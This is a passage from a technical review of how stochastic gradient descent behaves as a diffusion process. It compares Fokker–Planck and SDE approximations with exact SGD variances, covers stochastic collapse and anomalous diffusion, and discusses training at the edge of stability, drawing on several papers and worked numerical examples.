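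Chaudhari and Soatto argue that such currents are a general feature of deep learning. They write the stationary density as $\exp(-2B\Phi/\eta)$ and show that the potential $\Phi$ matches the training loss only if the noise is equal in all directions. When the noise is unequal, SGD's most likely locations are not the minima of the loss. They split the gradient into a part that shapes the density and a part that drives circulation. Assuming that the circulating part neither creates nor destroys probability, they conclude that typical paths are closed loops.

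In one example, the density has two peaks, and a rotating force of adjustable strength leaves the density unchanged. When the force is strong, the paths loop around the saddle point between the peaks. This force isn't the gradient of any loss, so the example doesn't show that training can behave this way.

Their evidence from a real network is also ambiguous. They trained a small network on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 epochs. The weights stayed correlated over very long times, and their changes from one epoch to the next had more slow components than independent random steps would. Long correlations are expected even without a current, because a weight's position along a direction of curvature $h$ stays correlated for a time of about $1/h$. The slow components in the changes are better evidence for circulation, but a steady drift could also produce them.

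Bradley and colleagues dispute the claim that unequal or changing noise must produce a current. They look for a density with $J=0$ and find

$$p \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{2B}{\eta}\,v(\theta)\Big), \qquad \nabla v = \Sigma_1^{-1}\Big(\nabla L + \frac{\eta}{2B}\nabla\!\cdot\Sigma_1\Big).$$

This works whenever the right-hand side of the second equation is the gradient of some function. If $\Sigma_1=H$ near a quadratic minimum, that side is $\theta$, so the density is a round Gaussian and there is no current, even if the noise is far stronger in some directions than others. Bradley and colleagues are therefore right that unequal noise alone is not enough to cause circulation. The noise must also be misaligned with the curvature, or vary with position in a way that stops the right-hand side from being a gradient.

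Noise that varies with the parameters can also shift the peak of the density without causing circulation. With a single parameter, where circulation is impossible, the peak shifts from a minimum with curvature $h$ by about $-\eta\Sigma'/2h$, toward less noise. The formula of Bradley and colleagues requires an invertible noise covariance, which a network with more parameters than training examples never has. For such networks, they modify SGD by adding a little noise of equal variance to every parameter and a penalty on large weights.

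### Where the noise vanishes

Many networks have points where every example's gradient is zero for some of the weights. For example, flipping the signs of both weights in a neuron that computes $w_2\tanh(w_1x)$ leaves its output unchanged. This symmetry makes both gradients zero at $w_1=w_2=0$, so SGD can never move the weights away from there. Similarly, two neurons with identical weights get identical gradients, so they stay identical for the rest of training.

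SGD can converge to a point where every example's gradient is zero, even if that point is not a minimum. Suppose two examples have losses $\tfrac12(1.9)y^2$ and $-\tfrac12(2.1)y^2$. The average loss is $-0.05y^2$, which has a maximum at $y=0$, so gradient descent on both examples moves away from that point. With $\eta=0.1$ and $B=1$, each SGD step multiplies $y$ by 0.81 or 1.21 with equal probability. Together, one step of each kind multiplies $y$ by about 0.98. A typical run therefore converges to the maximum, but a few runs grow so large that the average of $y$ over all runs rises by 1% per step.

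The diffusion captures this effect. If the curvature is $h$ and the noise variance is $s^2y^2$, then $\log|y|$ drifts at a rate of $-(h+\eta s^2/2)$, and runs collapse to zero whenever $h > -\eta s^2/2$. In the example, $h=-0.1$ is above the threshold of $-0.2$, so runs collapse. The zero-current solution of the Fokker–Planck equation then grows too fast near $y=0$ to have a finite integral, and the probability piles up in a spike at zero. The Gibbs density has no such spike because it is derived for noise that never vanishes.

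Feng Chen and colleagues (2023) called this *stochastic collapse*. They derived a similar condition, which depends on the strength of the noise relative to the curvature, and found vanishing and duplicate neurons in trained deep networks.

Symmetries that leave the loss constant along a whole curve have a gentler effect, as the curve of minima in the network $\hat y = w_1w_2x$ shows. Let $g$ be the average over the batch of the error times the input. An SGD step subtracts $\eta w_2g$ from $w_1$ and $\eta w_1g$ from $w_2$, and multiplying out the squares gives

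$$w_1^2 - w_2^2 \;\longrightarrow\; \big(1-\eta^2g^2\big)\big(w_1^2-w_2^2\big).$$

Gradient descent on the full dataset stops at a minimum, where the average $g$ is zero. Under SGD, if the model can't fit every example, the batch values of $g$ keep fluctuating around zero, so $g^2$ stays positive and the difference in size between the two weights keeps shrinking until they are equal. The loss is the same everywhere along this curve, so the noise alone determines where the density settles. Liu Ziyin and colleagues proved in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that noise has this balancing effect for a broad class of symmetries.

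### Whether training lasts long enough

Runs that start together at a minimum spread out along a direction of curvature $h$, and their variance at training time $t$ is $V_\infty(1-e^{-2ht})$, where $V_\infty$ is the stationary variance. At $\eta=0.1$, settling takes on the order of $5/h$ steps, which is 5 steps for a curvature of 1 but 5 million for a curvature of $10^{-6}$. Networks have many nearly flat directions, so most of the distribution may still be spreading when training stops.

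Ignashin and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the discrete update. In nearly flat directions, the variance grows in proportion to the number of steps, and it did not level off during the period they observed. Only the steep directions had a stationary distribution.

A unique stationary distribution can't depend on where training began, so if the final weights do, that is a sign that the run hasn't settled. In *Optimal Initialization Scale for Neural Networks with Locally Quadratic Loss Landscapes*, Horii and Has (2025) assume that training reaches the Gibbs density and use it to choose the size of the initial random weights. Yet in their fully connected networks, the variance of the final weights stayed proportional to the initial variance. This suggests that many weights had hardly moved, which undermines their assumption.

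Along some directions the loss has no minimum for the weights to settle into. Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, recorded the weights of a small digit classifier late in training. Along the direction of greatest movement, the weights kept drifting the same way because this widened the gap between the output for the correct class and the others. The loss fell exponentially with the distance moved, and the speed was proportional to the loss. Such a drift never stops, but it slows so that the distance grows only as the logarithm of time.

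### Smaller fluctuations in flatter directions

Feng and Tu also found a relation that contradicts the Gibbs density. They followed the 2,500 weights between two hidden layers of 50 neurons for ten epochs and applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. For each direction they measured the variance of the weights and the flatness $F$, the width of the region in which the loss stays below $e$ times its lowest value. The variance was proportional to about $F^{-4}$. Since the curvature is proportional to $F^{-2}$, the variance grew roughly as the square of the curvature, so the weights fluctuated most in the directions where the loss was steepest. Feng and Tu call this the *inverse variance–flatness relation*.

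They attribute it to differences between batches. Each batch has its own loss surface, with a minimum in a slightly different place, and pulls the weights toward that minimum. The pull is weaker in flat directions, so the weights diffuse more slowly there. For times much shorter than the settling time, their theory predicts a variance proportional to $F^{-2}$, and so to the curvature, which is a weaker dependence than they measured. The ordinary Fokker–Planck equation gives the same result before the distribution settles. If $\Sigma=H/B$ and $2ht$ is much less than 1, the variance is about $\eta ht/B$.

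Kühn and Rosenow attribute the extra steepness to principal component analysis, which they found distorts the results because it takes its directions from the same short stretch of path whose variance it then measures. When they used eigenvectors of the Hessian instead, the variance was the same in all steep directions, as the Fisher identity predicts, and proportional to the curvature in flatter ones.

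The smaller variance in flat directions has been attributed to shuffling. When training uses every example exactly once per epoch, the errors in the batch gradients cancel over the epoch, so the weights vary less in directions that take longer than an epoch to settle. Accounting for this lowered the predicted fluctuation of the loss along the 5,000 steepest directions by 62 percent.

Incomplete settling and shuffling both make the variance proportional to the curvature, but without shuffling the variance keeps growing toward the common value, while with shuffling it levels off below that value. Ignashin and colleagues drew each batch independently, so the diffusion predicts the continued growth they saw. Most practical training shuffles, so its flat directions may settle into a distribution that the standard equation does not describe correctly.

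### Displacement that grows as a power of time

Kunin and colleagues found that networks keep moving through parameter space long after their performance has levelled off. They observed *anomalous diffusion*, in which the distance travelled grows as a power of the number of steps that differs from the square root seen in Brownian motion. Other researchers have seen weights move faster than Brownian motion early in training and slower later, or travel a distance that grows as the logarithm of time.

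Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, propose to change the Fokker–Planck equation itself. They replace the time derivative with a *fractional derivative* of order $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal D_t^\alpha p = \frac{1}{\Gamma(1-\alpha)}\int_0^t \frac{\partial_\tau p(\theta,\tau)}{(t-\tau)^\alpha}\,d\tau.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which only sets the scale. The integral adds up past rates of change, weighting recent ones most heavily, so the density's evolution depends on its whole history. Physicists use such equations to describe particles that get stuck in the pores of a rock. Hennick and De Baerdemacker treat the low-loss region of parameter space as the porous material. The *learning coefficient* $\lambda$ measures how quickly the volume of good parameters shrinks as the allowed loss goes to zero, and the *spectral dimension* $d_s$ measures how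 quickly SGD explores that volume. The predicted distance grows as $t^{d_s/2\lambda}$.

When three small, already trained language models continued training on the same data, the measured exponents were 0.33, 0.32 and 0.49. The power law fitted each displacement curve well, with an $r^2$ of 0.98. For three image classifiers, the exponents were between 0.001 and 0.004. At 0.004, the distance grows by less than one percent when the time increases tenfold, so these networks had practically stopped moving.

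The good fits are weak evidence of pores. Hennick and De Baerdemacker get $d_s$ from the slope of the same displacement curve it is supposed to explain, so the fit shows only that the curve is close to a power law. Separately, they trained many small networks on a toy dataset and compared where the solutions ended up with samples from the Bayesian posterior. The two agreed closely after a correction with one adjustable length scale. But the stationary density in their theory is $\exp(-\gamma L/D)$, where $\gamma$ is a constant and $D$ the diffusion coefficient, and it is the same for a fractional and an ordinary time derivative, so the agreement doesn't favor either equation. As printed, the drift in their equation also has the wrong sign, which would push probability uphill and contradict this density.

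The ordinary Fokker–Planck equation can produce slow power laws without any memory. Suppose $\Sigma=H/B$ and the number of directions with curvature above $h$ is proportional to $h^{-a}$, for some $a$ between 0 and 1. By time $t$, the variance has stopped growing in directions with curvature well above $1/t$, while flatter directions are still spreading. Summing the variance $\frac{\eta}{2B}(1-e^{-2ht})$ over all directions gives a total proportional to $t^a$, so the distance grows as $t^{a/2}$. With $a=2/3$ the distance grows as $t^{1/3}$, close to the exponents of two of the language models. Kunin and colleagues likewise trace anomalous diffusion to the interaction of the learning rate, batch size and momentum with the noise and the Hessian.

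The master equation also has no memory for plain SGD with independent batches, since the distribution of the next parameters depends only on the current ones. Momentum and shuffling carry information from earlier steps, but one can include it by tracking the velocity and the examples already used. A fractional equation may still usefully summarize how a few measured quantities, such as the total displacement, change over time.

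## What goes wrong when the learning rate is not small?

The Fokker–Planck equation is accurate only when $\eta h$ is much less than 1 in every direction of curvature $h$, but in real networks $\eta h$ often rises toward 2 in the directions of highest curvature. SGD on a quadratic loss with one parameter can be solved exactly, so we can see how the diffusion approximation fails as $\eta h$ grows.

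### A quadratic with an exact answer

Suppose the loss on a batch is $G\theta + \tfrac12 H\theta^2$, where $G$ and $H$ vary independently from batch to batch. $G$ has mean zero and variance $d$, which is the gradient noise at the minimum. $H$ has mean $\lambda$ and variance $\Gamma$. $H$ varies because the loss has a different curvature for each example, and this variation is called *curvature noise*. In the straight-line example, the three data points have curvatures 0, 1 and 4 along the slope. Both $d$ and $\Gamma$ shrink as $1/B$.

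A step takes $\theta$ to $(1-\eta H)\theta - \eta G$. Once the mean has settled at zero, the variance $V$ changes by

$$V \;\longrightarrow\; \big[(1-\eta\lambda)^2 + \eta^2\Gamma\big]V + \eta^2 d.$$

The diffusion has drift $-\lambda\theta$ and noise variance $d + \Gamma\theta^2$. The two long-run variances are

$$V_{\text{SGD}} = \frac{\eta d}{\lambda(2-\eta\lambda) - \eta\Gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{diffusion}} = \frac{\eta d}{2\lambda - \eta\Gamma}.$$

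Ignashin and colleagues use this example to compare the two. The formulas differ only by the term $\eta\lambda^2$ in the denominator. With $\lambda=1$, $\eta=0.5$ and $d=1$ they give:

| Curvature noise $\Gamma$ | Variance under SGD | Variance under the diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3.5 | grows without limit | 2 |

For any $\Gamma$ between 3 and 4, the diffusion predicts a finite variance, but SGD's variance diverges. At $\Gamma = 3.5$, each SGD step multiplies the variance by 1.125, while the diffusion without its constant noise $d$ would shrink it by 12 percent in the same time.

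Not every run diverges when the variance grows. If the curvature noise is Gaussian with $\Gamma=3.5$, the factor $|1-\eta H|$ is typically about 0.57, so most runs stay near the minimum. A few runs draw several extreme curvatures in a row and move far enough away to make the variance infinite, so the distribution has heavy tails. A loss that flattens out far from the minimum can also prevent divergence that would occur on a quadratic. *SGD with Large Learning Rates* (Emmanouilidis, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a linear classifier on separable data can return to stability and converge faster at learning rates above the classical limit.

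The term $\eta\lambda^2$ depends on the learning rate but not on the batch size, so it also breaks the linear scaling rule. Suppose $\Gamma=0$, $\lambda=1$ and the single-example noise variance is 1. The variance under SGD is 0.053 with $\eta=0.1$ and $B=1$, and 0.25 with $\eta=1.6$ and $B=16$, although $\eta/B$ is the same. The diffusion gives 0.05 in both cases.

### Many directions and momentum

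Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, solved the problem for any number of parameters. Near a minimum with Hessian $H$, the stationary covariance $V$ satisfies

$$HV + VH - \eta HVH = \eta\Sigma.$$

Without the third term, this is the Lyapunov equation. The noise must have a finite covariance but doesn't have to be Gaussian. If the noise covariance varies with the parameters, as it does when the curvature is noisy, $\Sigma$ is the covariance averaged over the stationary distribution.

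Along an eigenvector with curvature $h$ and noise variance $\Sigma_{hh}$, the parameter variance is $\eta\Sigma_{hh}/\big(h(2-\eta h)\big)$. The diffusion underestimates this variance by a fraction $\eta h/2$, which is 5 percent at $\eta h = 0.1$, 50 percent at $\eta h = 1$ and 90 percent at $\eta h = 1.8$. In the straight-line example with large batches and $\eta=0.5$, the variance in the steep direction is $0.56\,\eta/B$, but the diffusion gives $0.23\,\eta/B$. In the gentle direction the variance is $0.16\,\eta/B$, and the diffusion gives $0.15\,\eta/B$. Steep directions contribute most to the loss, so the diffusion also underestimates the average excess loss, giving $0.29\,\eta/B$ when the actual value is $0.69\,\eta/B$.

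When the noise is proportional to the curvature, $\Sigma = H/B$, the diffusion predicts the same variance in every direction. The exact variance along a direction with curvature $h$ is $\frac{\eta}{B}\cdot\frac{1}{2-\eta h}$, so runs spread out most along the steepest directions.

Liu and colleagues also solved SGD with momentum. If each step keeps a fraction $\beta$ of the previous one and the noise shares its eigenvectors with the Hessian, the variance is

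$$\frac{\eta\,\Sigma_{hh}}{(1-\beta)\,h\,\big(2-\frac{\eta h}{1+\beta}\big)}.$$

With momentum $\beta=0.9$, the variance diverges at $\eta h = 3.8$ instead of 2. At $\eta h=0.5$, the diffusion approximation underestimates the variance by 13 percent, compared with 25 percent without momentum.

Finite steps distort the stationary distribution even when the noise is ideal. *Langevin sampling* adds Gaussian noise to each step, with a variance chosen to produce the Gibbs density at temperature $T$. For a single parameter, *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) gives the sampler's average loss as $T/(2-\eta h)$, compared with $T/2$ under the Gibbs density. At $\eta h = 0.5$, the sampler's average loss is a third too high.

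### Measuring the gap in a language model

Ignashin and colleagues tested the exact variance on NanoGPT, a GPT-style language model with 6.6 million parameters. They trained it with SGD on Wikipedia text until the loss stopped improving, then took 100 gradient steps on the full dataset to get close to a stationary point. From there they started 50 independent runs at each of three learning rates and measured the variance across runs along the 20 steepest directions they could find, whose curvatures were between 46 and 56. They fitted the noise scale to the variance at the smallest learning rate and used the same value at the other two.

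| Learning rate | $\eta\lambda$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 0.05 | the two predictions agree within 3% |
| 0.005 | about 0.25 | the exact formula stays within the error bars |
| 0.010 | about 0.5 | the diffusion is about 23% too low, and the exact formula stays within the error bars |

At the largest learning rate, $\eta\lambda/2$ is 0.25, so the gap there is about what the formulas predict. The fitted constant can't explain the gap, because a constant can't make the ratio of variance to learning rate change with the learning rate. The absolute level is less certain, because a separate estimate of the noise scale from the gradients was 19 percent lower, a difference almost as large as the effect.

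The experiment has two other weaknesses. Fifty runs determine each variance only to within about 20 percent, so the evidence depends on the average over 20 directions. The model was also poorly trained. Its validation loss of 6.63 means that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 760. The experiment therefore confirms the finite-step correction along steep directions of a real network, but at a higher loss than most people would accept.

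### Why a more accurate SDE can give a worse variance

The drift of the second-order SDE of Li, Tai and E descends the *modified loss* $L + \tfrac{\eta}{4}|\nabla L|^2$.

David Barrett and Benoit Dherin derived the same modified loss in 2020 for gradient descent without noise. They used *backward error analysis*, which looks for a continuous flow that passes through the points where the discrete steps land. On the quadratic with $\Gamma=0$, each step multiplies the mean by $1-\eta\lambda$, and a flow with decay rate $r$ multiplies it by $e^{-r\eta}$. The two agree if

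$$r = -\frac{\ln(1-\eta\lambda)}{\eta} = \lambda + \frac{\eta\lambda^2}{2} + \frac{\eta^2\lambda^3}{3} + \cdots$$

The modified loss keeps the first two terms of the series, which makes the mean more accurate. With $\lambda=1$ and $\eta=0.5$, the exact rate is 1.39, the modified loss gives 1.25 and the original loss gives 1. The series stops converging when $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 1, because SGD then jumps from one side of the minimum to the other at every step, which a one-dimensional flow cannot do.

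The long-run variance gets worse, however. *Error analysis for stochastic gradient optimization schemes using modified equations* (2024) notes that the two SDEs have the same diffusion coefficient and differ only in their drift. A stronger pull toward the minimum with the same noise gives a narrower distribution, although the standard SDE's is already too narrow. Splitting one step into two effects shows where each SDE goes wrong:

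| Process | Share of old variance left after one step | Variance added by one step | Long-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Standard SDE | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Second-order SDE | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.2 |

SGD adds its noise all at once at the end of a step. In the SDEs, the noise arrives gradually, and the drift removes part of it before the step ends. The second-order SDE is closer to SGD in the first effect but removes even more of the new noise.

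This doesn't contradict the theorem that its weak error is of order $\eta^2$. Expanding the three variances in the learning rate gives

$$\frac{\eta d}{2\lambda}\Big(1+\frac{\eta\lambda}{2}+\cdots\Big), \qquad \frac{\eta d}{2\lambda}, \qquad \frac{\eta d}{2\lambda}\Big(1-\frac{\eta\lambda}{2}+\cdots\Big)$$

for SGD, the standard SDE and the second-order SDE. The errors are about $\eta^2d/4$ for the standard SDE and $\eta^2d/2$ for the second-order one. Both are of order $\eta^2$, so for this particular quantity the standard SDE does better than its own theorem guarantees. The second-order SDE is still the better approximation overall, because it is more accurate for the mean.

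To match SGD exactly at $\eta\lambda=0.5$, an SDE would need the exact decay rate and 1.85 times as much noise variance. *A Hessian-Aware Stochastic Differential Equation for Modelling SGD* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2024) derives such an equation by letting the Hessian change both the drift and the diffusion. On a quadratic loss, it reproduces the distribution of SGD exactly if the noise and the Hessian have the same eigenvectors, or if the learning rate is small enough. When $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 1, the equation needs complex numbers because the logarithm of $1-\eta\lambda$ is complex.

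They also show that no linear SDE can match SGD in every case. Suppose the noise acts along a single direction that isn't an eigenvector of the Hessian. After one SGD step from a common starting point, the parameters from different runs lie on a line. In a linear SDE, the drift changes the direction of earlier noise while new noise is still being added, so the parameters spread over a plane.

Simulations on quadratic losses at $\eta=2.1$, averaged over 1,000 runs, show how the older equations fail. SGD left the minimum, but both the standard and the second-order SDE stayed there. SGD also left a saddle point, while the second-order SDE did not. The second-order SDE stays at the saddle because its modified loss changes a curvature $h$ into $h + \eta h^2/2$. At $\eta=2.1$, a downhill direction with $h=-1$ gets a curvature of $+0.05$, which turns the saddle into a minimum. In SGD, each step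 multiplies the distance from the saddle along that direction by 3.1.

### The squared-gradient term

The diffusion lacks the term $\eta\lambda^2$, which comes from the squared mean gradient. Ignashin and colleagues want to restore the squared mean gradient to the Fokker–Planck equation. With the diffusion coefficient $\eta\,[D + (\nabla L)^2]$, where $D = d + \Gamma\theta^2$, the long-run variance matches SGD's exactly.

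They count the missing term as equal in order to the diffusion because both carry a factor of $\eta^2$ per step, but this makes it look larger than it is. In the stationary state, runs stay close to the minimum, and the average squared gradient is itself proportional to $\eta$. With $\Gamma=0$, its ratio to the noise variance is

$$\frac{\lambda^2V}{d} = \frac{\eta\lambda}{2-\eta\lambda}.$$

The ratio of the missing term to the diffusion term is 0.03 at $\eta\lambda=0.05$, one third at $\eta\lambda=0.5$, and 1 at $\eta\lambda=1$. The missing term is therefore as large as the diffusion term only when the learning rate is large enough for a single step to reach the minimum.

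While the distribution is still changing, the added term needs the second time derivative of the density to cancel it, as in the derivation of the standard equation. Schmid and Murray therefore keep both and write

$$\Big(\partial_t + \frac{\eta}{2}\partial_t^2\Big)p = \nabla\!\cdot(p\nabla L) + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{i,j}\partial_i\partial_j\big(M_{ij}\,p\big),$$

where $M$ is the second moment of the batch gradient.

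### Equations for the mean and the covariance

Nobody can solve this equation for a whole network, so Schmid and Murray follow only the mean $m$ of the runs and their covariance $C$. They assume that the cloud is nearly Gaussian and narrow compared with the distance over which the gradient changes. Write $D_t$ for $\partial_t + \frac{\eta}{2}\partial_t^2$, $H$ for the Hessian of a batch's loss, and $\bar H$ for its average over batches. Their equations are

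$$D_t m = -\nabla L(m) - \tfrac12\nabla\operatorname{Tr}(C\bar H),$$

$$D_t C = -(C\bar H+\bar HC) + \eta\,\mathbb E[HCH] + \eta\,\Sigma + \frac{\eta}{2}\big(K+K^\top\big).$$

The mean descends $L + \tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}(C\bar H)$, which is the loss averaged over the cloud, to second order. The extra term pushes the mean toward flatter regions, and pushes harder when the cloud is wide. In the second equation, curvature narrows the cloud, gradient noise widens it, and $\eta\,\mathbb E[HCH]$ accounts for overshooting and for differences in curvature between batches. The matrix $K$ is the covariance across batches between the gradient and $\nabla\operatorname{Tr}(CH)$, and is zero when the loss is quadratic.

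For the example with one parameter, the second equation becomes $D_tC = -2\lambda C + \eta(\lambda^2+\Gamma)C + \eta d$. Its stationary solution matches SGD's exactly, including the divergence at $\Gamma=3.5$. The mean obeys $D_tm=-\lambda m$. If the mean starts at 1 with an initial velocity of $-1$, it is 0.27 after two steps at $\eta=0.5$, close to SGD's 0.25. The second-order SDE gives 0.29, and the standard SDE gives 0.37.

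Gradient descent on a quadratic diverges when $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2, but the equation for the mean has no growing solution at any learning rate. The instability appears only in the covariance. For training on the full dataset, Schmid and Murray therefore interpret the mean as the average of two successive positions and the variance as the squared size of the oscillation around that average.

Schmid and Murray tested the equations in three settings. The simplest is a loss with a single parameter and two minima, one of them sharp. They ran gradient descent on it without batch noise from 10,000 slightly different starting points. At $\eta=0.01$ the runs settled in the sharp minimum, and at $\eta=0.1$ they escaped to the wider one. The equations correctly predicted that the variance would blow up near the sharp minimum, but they can't describe the escape, so Schmid and Murray stopped the calculation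 after step 4 and restarted it at step 7 from the simulated mean and variance.

The second test used the linear network with eight parameters, which learns one feature of its task at a time and passes near a saddle point before learning each one. The predicted loss curve was much closer to SGD's than gradient flow's was, especially at large learning rates and small batches. The predicted variance along downhill directions rose and fell at the right times, but its peaks were too high. The overshoot grew with the skewness of the parameter distribution, which the Gaussian assumption sets to zero. Gradient flow is a weak baseline because it has no noise, so the comparison doesn't show how much the finite-step terms improve on the standard SDE.

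For the classifier of handwritten zeros and ones, which has 4,753 parameters, the predicted mean differed from the mean of 256 SGD runs by no more than the sampling error. Leaving out the covariance increased the error in the mean by 4 to 13 percent, most at the smallest of the three batch sizes. For batches of 256 or more, the predicted total variance was within 10 percent of the measured variance over a hundredfold range.

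The equations failed at smaller batch sizes. The error in the variance grew as the distribution of the loss across runs developed heavier tails, and at a batch size of 32 some of the ensembles diverged. A mean and a covariance can't describe runs that split between several minima. The method is also limited to small networks because it needs the full covariance matrix and the Hessian at every step.

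### Exact densities

Even the correct variance doesn't determine the shape of the distribution. *Stationary probability distributions of stochastic gradient descent* (McCann, 2021) compares the stationary solutions of the master equation and the Fokker–Planck equation. It splits the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$ into two equally likely batches with losses $\tfrac12(1+b)\theta^2+\theta$ and $\tfrac12(1-b)\theta^2-\theta$. This is the worked example with $\lambda=1$, $d=1$ and $\Gamma=b^2$, except that the slope and the curvature now vary together. The variance formula is unchanged.

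McCann solved some cases exactly and the rest by *Ulam's method*. This method divides the line into small cells and calculates what fraction of each cell a step sends to every other cell. The stationary distribution is the one that the resulting matrix leaves unchanged. For $b=0$, a step takes $\theta$ to $(1-\eta)\theta\pm\eta$, as in the earlier two-example problem at half the learning rate, and three cases have simple solutions:

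| Learning rate | Stationary distribution of SGD | Variance of SGD | Variance of the standard diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | uniform between −1 and 1 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| 1 | half the runs at −1, half at 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | uniform between −3 and 3 | 3 | 0.75 |

At $\eta=0.5$, each step shrinks the interval from −1 to 1 by half and moves it to the left or right half of the original, so a uniform distribution on the interval stays uniform. The diffusion's Gaussian density puts almost 5 percent of runs outside the interval.

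McCann proved that SGD has no continuous stationary density for learning rates between 0.5 and 1. At $\eta=0.75$, a step moves every run in the interval into either $[-1,-0.5]$ or $[0.5,1]$, leaving a gap in the middle. The next step opens a gap in each of those pieces, and so on. In the end the runs occupy a set of points whose total length is zero, whereas the Fokker–Planck density is smooth at every learning rate.

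Curvature noise also makes the two distributions cover different ranges. For $b=0.5$ and a learning rate below $2/3$, an SGD run that starts between −2 and 2 stays there. The stationary density of the diffusion extends from −2 to infinity, because the noise can always push the diffusion further right.

The two densities converge as the learning rate shrinks, but slowly. In McCann's calculations, the largest gap between them fell more slowly than $\sqrt\eta$, and the total area between them fell more slowly than $\eta$. This is consistent with weak approximation, which concerns only the averages of smooth functions.

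The Fokker–Planck equation gives the correct long-run mean at every learning rate below the stability limit, because the average step on a quadratic always points toward the minimum. At $\eta=1$ every run is at −1 or 1, but the average position over many steps is still 0. Averaging the parameters over time can therefore find a minimum that no individual run reaches.

When a loss has two minima, SGD and the Fokker–Planck equation can have different numbers of stationary distributions. McCann took a polynomial with one deep, narrow well and one shallower, wider well, and split it between two batches in three ways. At small learning rates, SGD had two stationary distributions, one in each well, so a run stayed in the well where it started. The Fokker–Planck equation had only one, concentrated in the deep well for two of the splits and in the shallow well for the third. At larger learning rates,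 SGD also had a single stationary distribution. For one of the splits, it put more probability in the shallow well, while the Fokker–Planck density put more in the deep one.

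## What happens when curvature reaches the stability limit of the learning rate?

On a quadratic, gradient descent diverges along any direction whose curvature $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, because every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away. The diffusion has no such limit because it moves continuously, and its mean displacement from the minimum shrinks like $e^{-ht}$ for any positive curvature. At $\eta h = 2.5$, one step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement by $-1.5$, while the diffusion multiplies its mean displacement by 0.08 in the same time. If the noise is constant, the Fokker–Planck density also keeps narrowing as the curvature rises past $2/\eta$, where SGD would leave the minimum.

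### Full-batch training climbs to the limit

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness of networks trained on the full dataset at every step. One, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units, was trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. At a learning rate of 2/600, its sharpness dipped briefly and then rose until the network classified 99 percent of the images correctly. They call this rise *progressive sharpening* and don't know why it happens. It is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. When they trained a VGG image classifier by gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,228.

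At a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness of the small network reached the limit of $2/\eta = 200$. The parameters then began to oscillate along the steepest direction, with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic. The loss spiked about 215 steps later, but training didn't diverge. In such runs the sharpness hovers at or just above $2/\eta$, and the loss goes up and down over short periods while falling over long ones. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the *edge of stability*.

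In one run that had reached the edge, cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 made the sharpness rise immediately and stop at the new limit of 300, so the learning rate had been limiting it. With momentum $\beta$, the sharpness levels off at that method's limit, $2(1+\beta)/\eta$. Training with a learning rate small enough to avoid the edge is possible but slow, and in one comparison it took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000.

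### Why the sharpness stops rising

Alex Damian and colleagues explained the plateau in 2023 by a mechanism they called *self-stabilization*. A loss with two parameters shows how it works:

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac12\,y\,x^2 - a\,y.$$

Here $y$ is the curvature along $x$, and the slope $-a$ makes it rise, which imitates progressive sharpening. Gradient descent gives

$$x \to (1-\eta y)\,x, \qquad y \to y + \eta\big(a - \tfrac12x^2\big).$$

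While $y$ is below $2/\eta$, $x$ shrinks and $y$ climbs. Above $2/\eta$, $x$ changes sign at every step and grows. Once $\tfrac12x^2$ exceeds $a$, $y$ falls back below $2/\eta$ and $x$ shrinks again. With $\eta=0.1$ and $a=1$, there is a steady cycle in which $y$ stays at 20 while $x$ alternates between $\sqrt2$ and $-\sqrt2$. In runs that start near this cycle, the sharpness swings above and below 20.

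The same thing happens in a general loss because of its third derivatives. An oscillation of size $x$ along the steepest direction adds $\tfrac12x^2\nabla S$ to the gradient, where $S$ is the sharpness. Stepping against this term lowers the sharpness whichever side of the valley the parameters are on. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) summarizes a proof by Damian and colleagues that, for a limited number of steps, gradient descent stays close to the sum of a calculable oscillation and a path that descends the loss while keeping $S$ at or below $2/\eta$. The proof assumes that only one Hessian eigenvalue is near the limit.

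In 2024 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues introduced *central flows*, which follow the average path and leave out the individual oscillations. As Schmid and Murray describe it, the flow descends $L + \tfrac12\sigma^2S$, where $\sigma^2$ is the squared size of the oscillation needed to keep the sharpness $S$ at $2/\eta$. In the example, $\sigma^2 = 2a$.

Schmid and Murray obtain the same flow from their equations for the mean and covariance of the parameters. Along the steepest direction, the variance follows

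$$\Big(\partial_t + \frac\eta2\partial_t^2\Big)\sigma^2 = S\,(\eta S-2)\,\sigma^2,$$

so it grows when $S$ is above $2/\eta$ and shrinks when $S$ is below it. The growing variance pushes the sharpness down, and the two balance at the edge. The standard diffusion lacks the term $\eta S^2$, so a continuous equation can describe training at the edge only if it includes the overshooting.

Without that term, the standard SDE fails on the two-parameter loss. When noise of variance 40 is added to the gradient along $x$, again with $\eta=0.1$ and $a=1$, the SDE gives $x$ a variance of about $2/y$. This variance pushes $y$ down at a rate of $1/y$, while the slope pushes it up at a rate of 1, so $y$ rises forever once it is well above 1. Under SGD, $y$ stops just below 20.

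### SGD and batch sharpness

With small batches, the sharpness settles below $2/\eta$, and further below for smaller batches. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* proposes that a different quantity reaches the limit. Let $g_B$ and $H_B$ be the gradient and the Hessian of the loss on one batch. Their *batch sharpness* is

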